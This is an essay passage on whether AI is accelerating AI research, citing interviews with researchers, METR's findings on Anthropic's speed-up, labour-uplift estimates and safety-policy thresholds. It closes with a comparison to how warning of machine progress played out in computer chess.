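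Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether progress would be continuous. Most of those at the leading companies saw a clear path in which models get better at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole projects. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would need new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. The sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and some had joined AI companies because they already believed in rapid progress.

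Field and colleagues also asked what would change their minds. The most common answers were:

- models that write long programs correctly or work alone on longer tasks, with several people citing METR's time horizons
- single demonstrations, such as a new algorithm or success in a mathematics olympiad
- a tenfold increase in what AI researchers get done
- companies keeping their best models to themselves

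Evidence on the third of these soon appeared. METR spent months inside Anthropic with unusual access to its data, and reported in November 2026 that the company's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for this speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

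Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimated from this how much researchers' labour has sped up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from using more computing power, so better methods must arrive two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so she settled on about ten times. She called this very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

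METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that measured part of this directly. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from a few months' progress in models. The pilot covered only one task, and that task suits AI very well because anyone can check whether a program runs faster.

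A milestone that researchers named in 2025 may have arrived about a year later, but outsiders can hardly check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half had expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth had expected a public release.

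The delay matters as much as the secrecy. A change of pace shows up only after enough time has passed to compare it with the old pace. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and the public learned of it thirteen months later. At the pace of computer chess, machines would gain 50 rating points during a delay that long, out of a gap of hundreds. If progress were ten times faster, the delay would be longer than the eight months of warning.

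Anthropic had at least written a rule in advance, as Grace recommended. Its safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meaning capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. If she is right, the rule took effect only after most of the acceleration it describes had begun.

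The researchers were split on whether governments should set such limits, known as red lines. One objected that a precise threshold eventually stops matching the danger it stands for, while a vague one cannot be enforced. Another feared that limits would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Almost all favoured making companies disclose more, which would let outsiders estimate G and r for themselves without slowing anything down. In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

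### How chess may mislead

Chess probably makes warning look easier than it would be for AI in general. Chess players had one agreed rating scale, but which AI model leads depends on what is measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trails it by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Deep Blue played Kasparov in public, and anyone with a copy of Fritz could check its moves, while the best evidence about AI research is inside companies. The stakes in chess were also low, so reacting late did almost no harm. Higher stakes could help, because more people would be watching, but they also give companies and governments more reason to hide what they have. No chess machine improved its own successors, either. Deep Blue was no better than Deep Thought at designing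 chips, so people had to do that work each time, and the gain stayed near 50 points a year for decades. Dividing the remaining gap by the current rate of gain works as a forecast only while AI does not speed up its own development.
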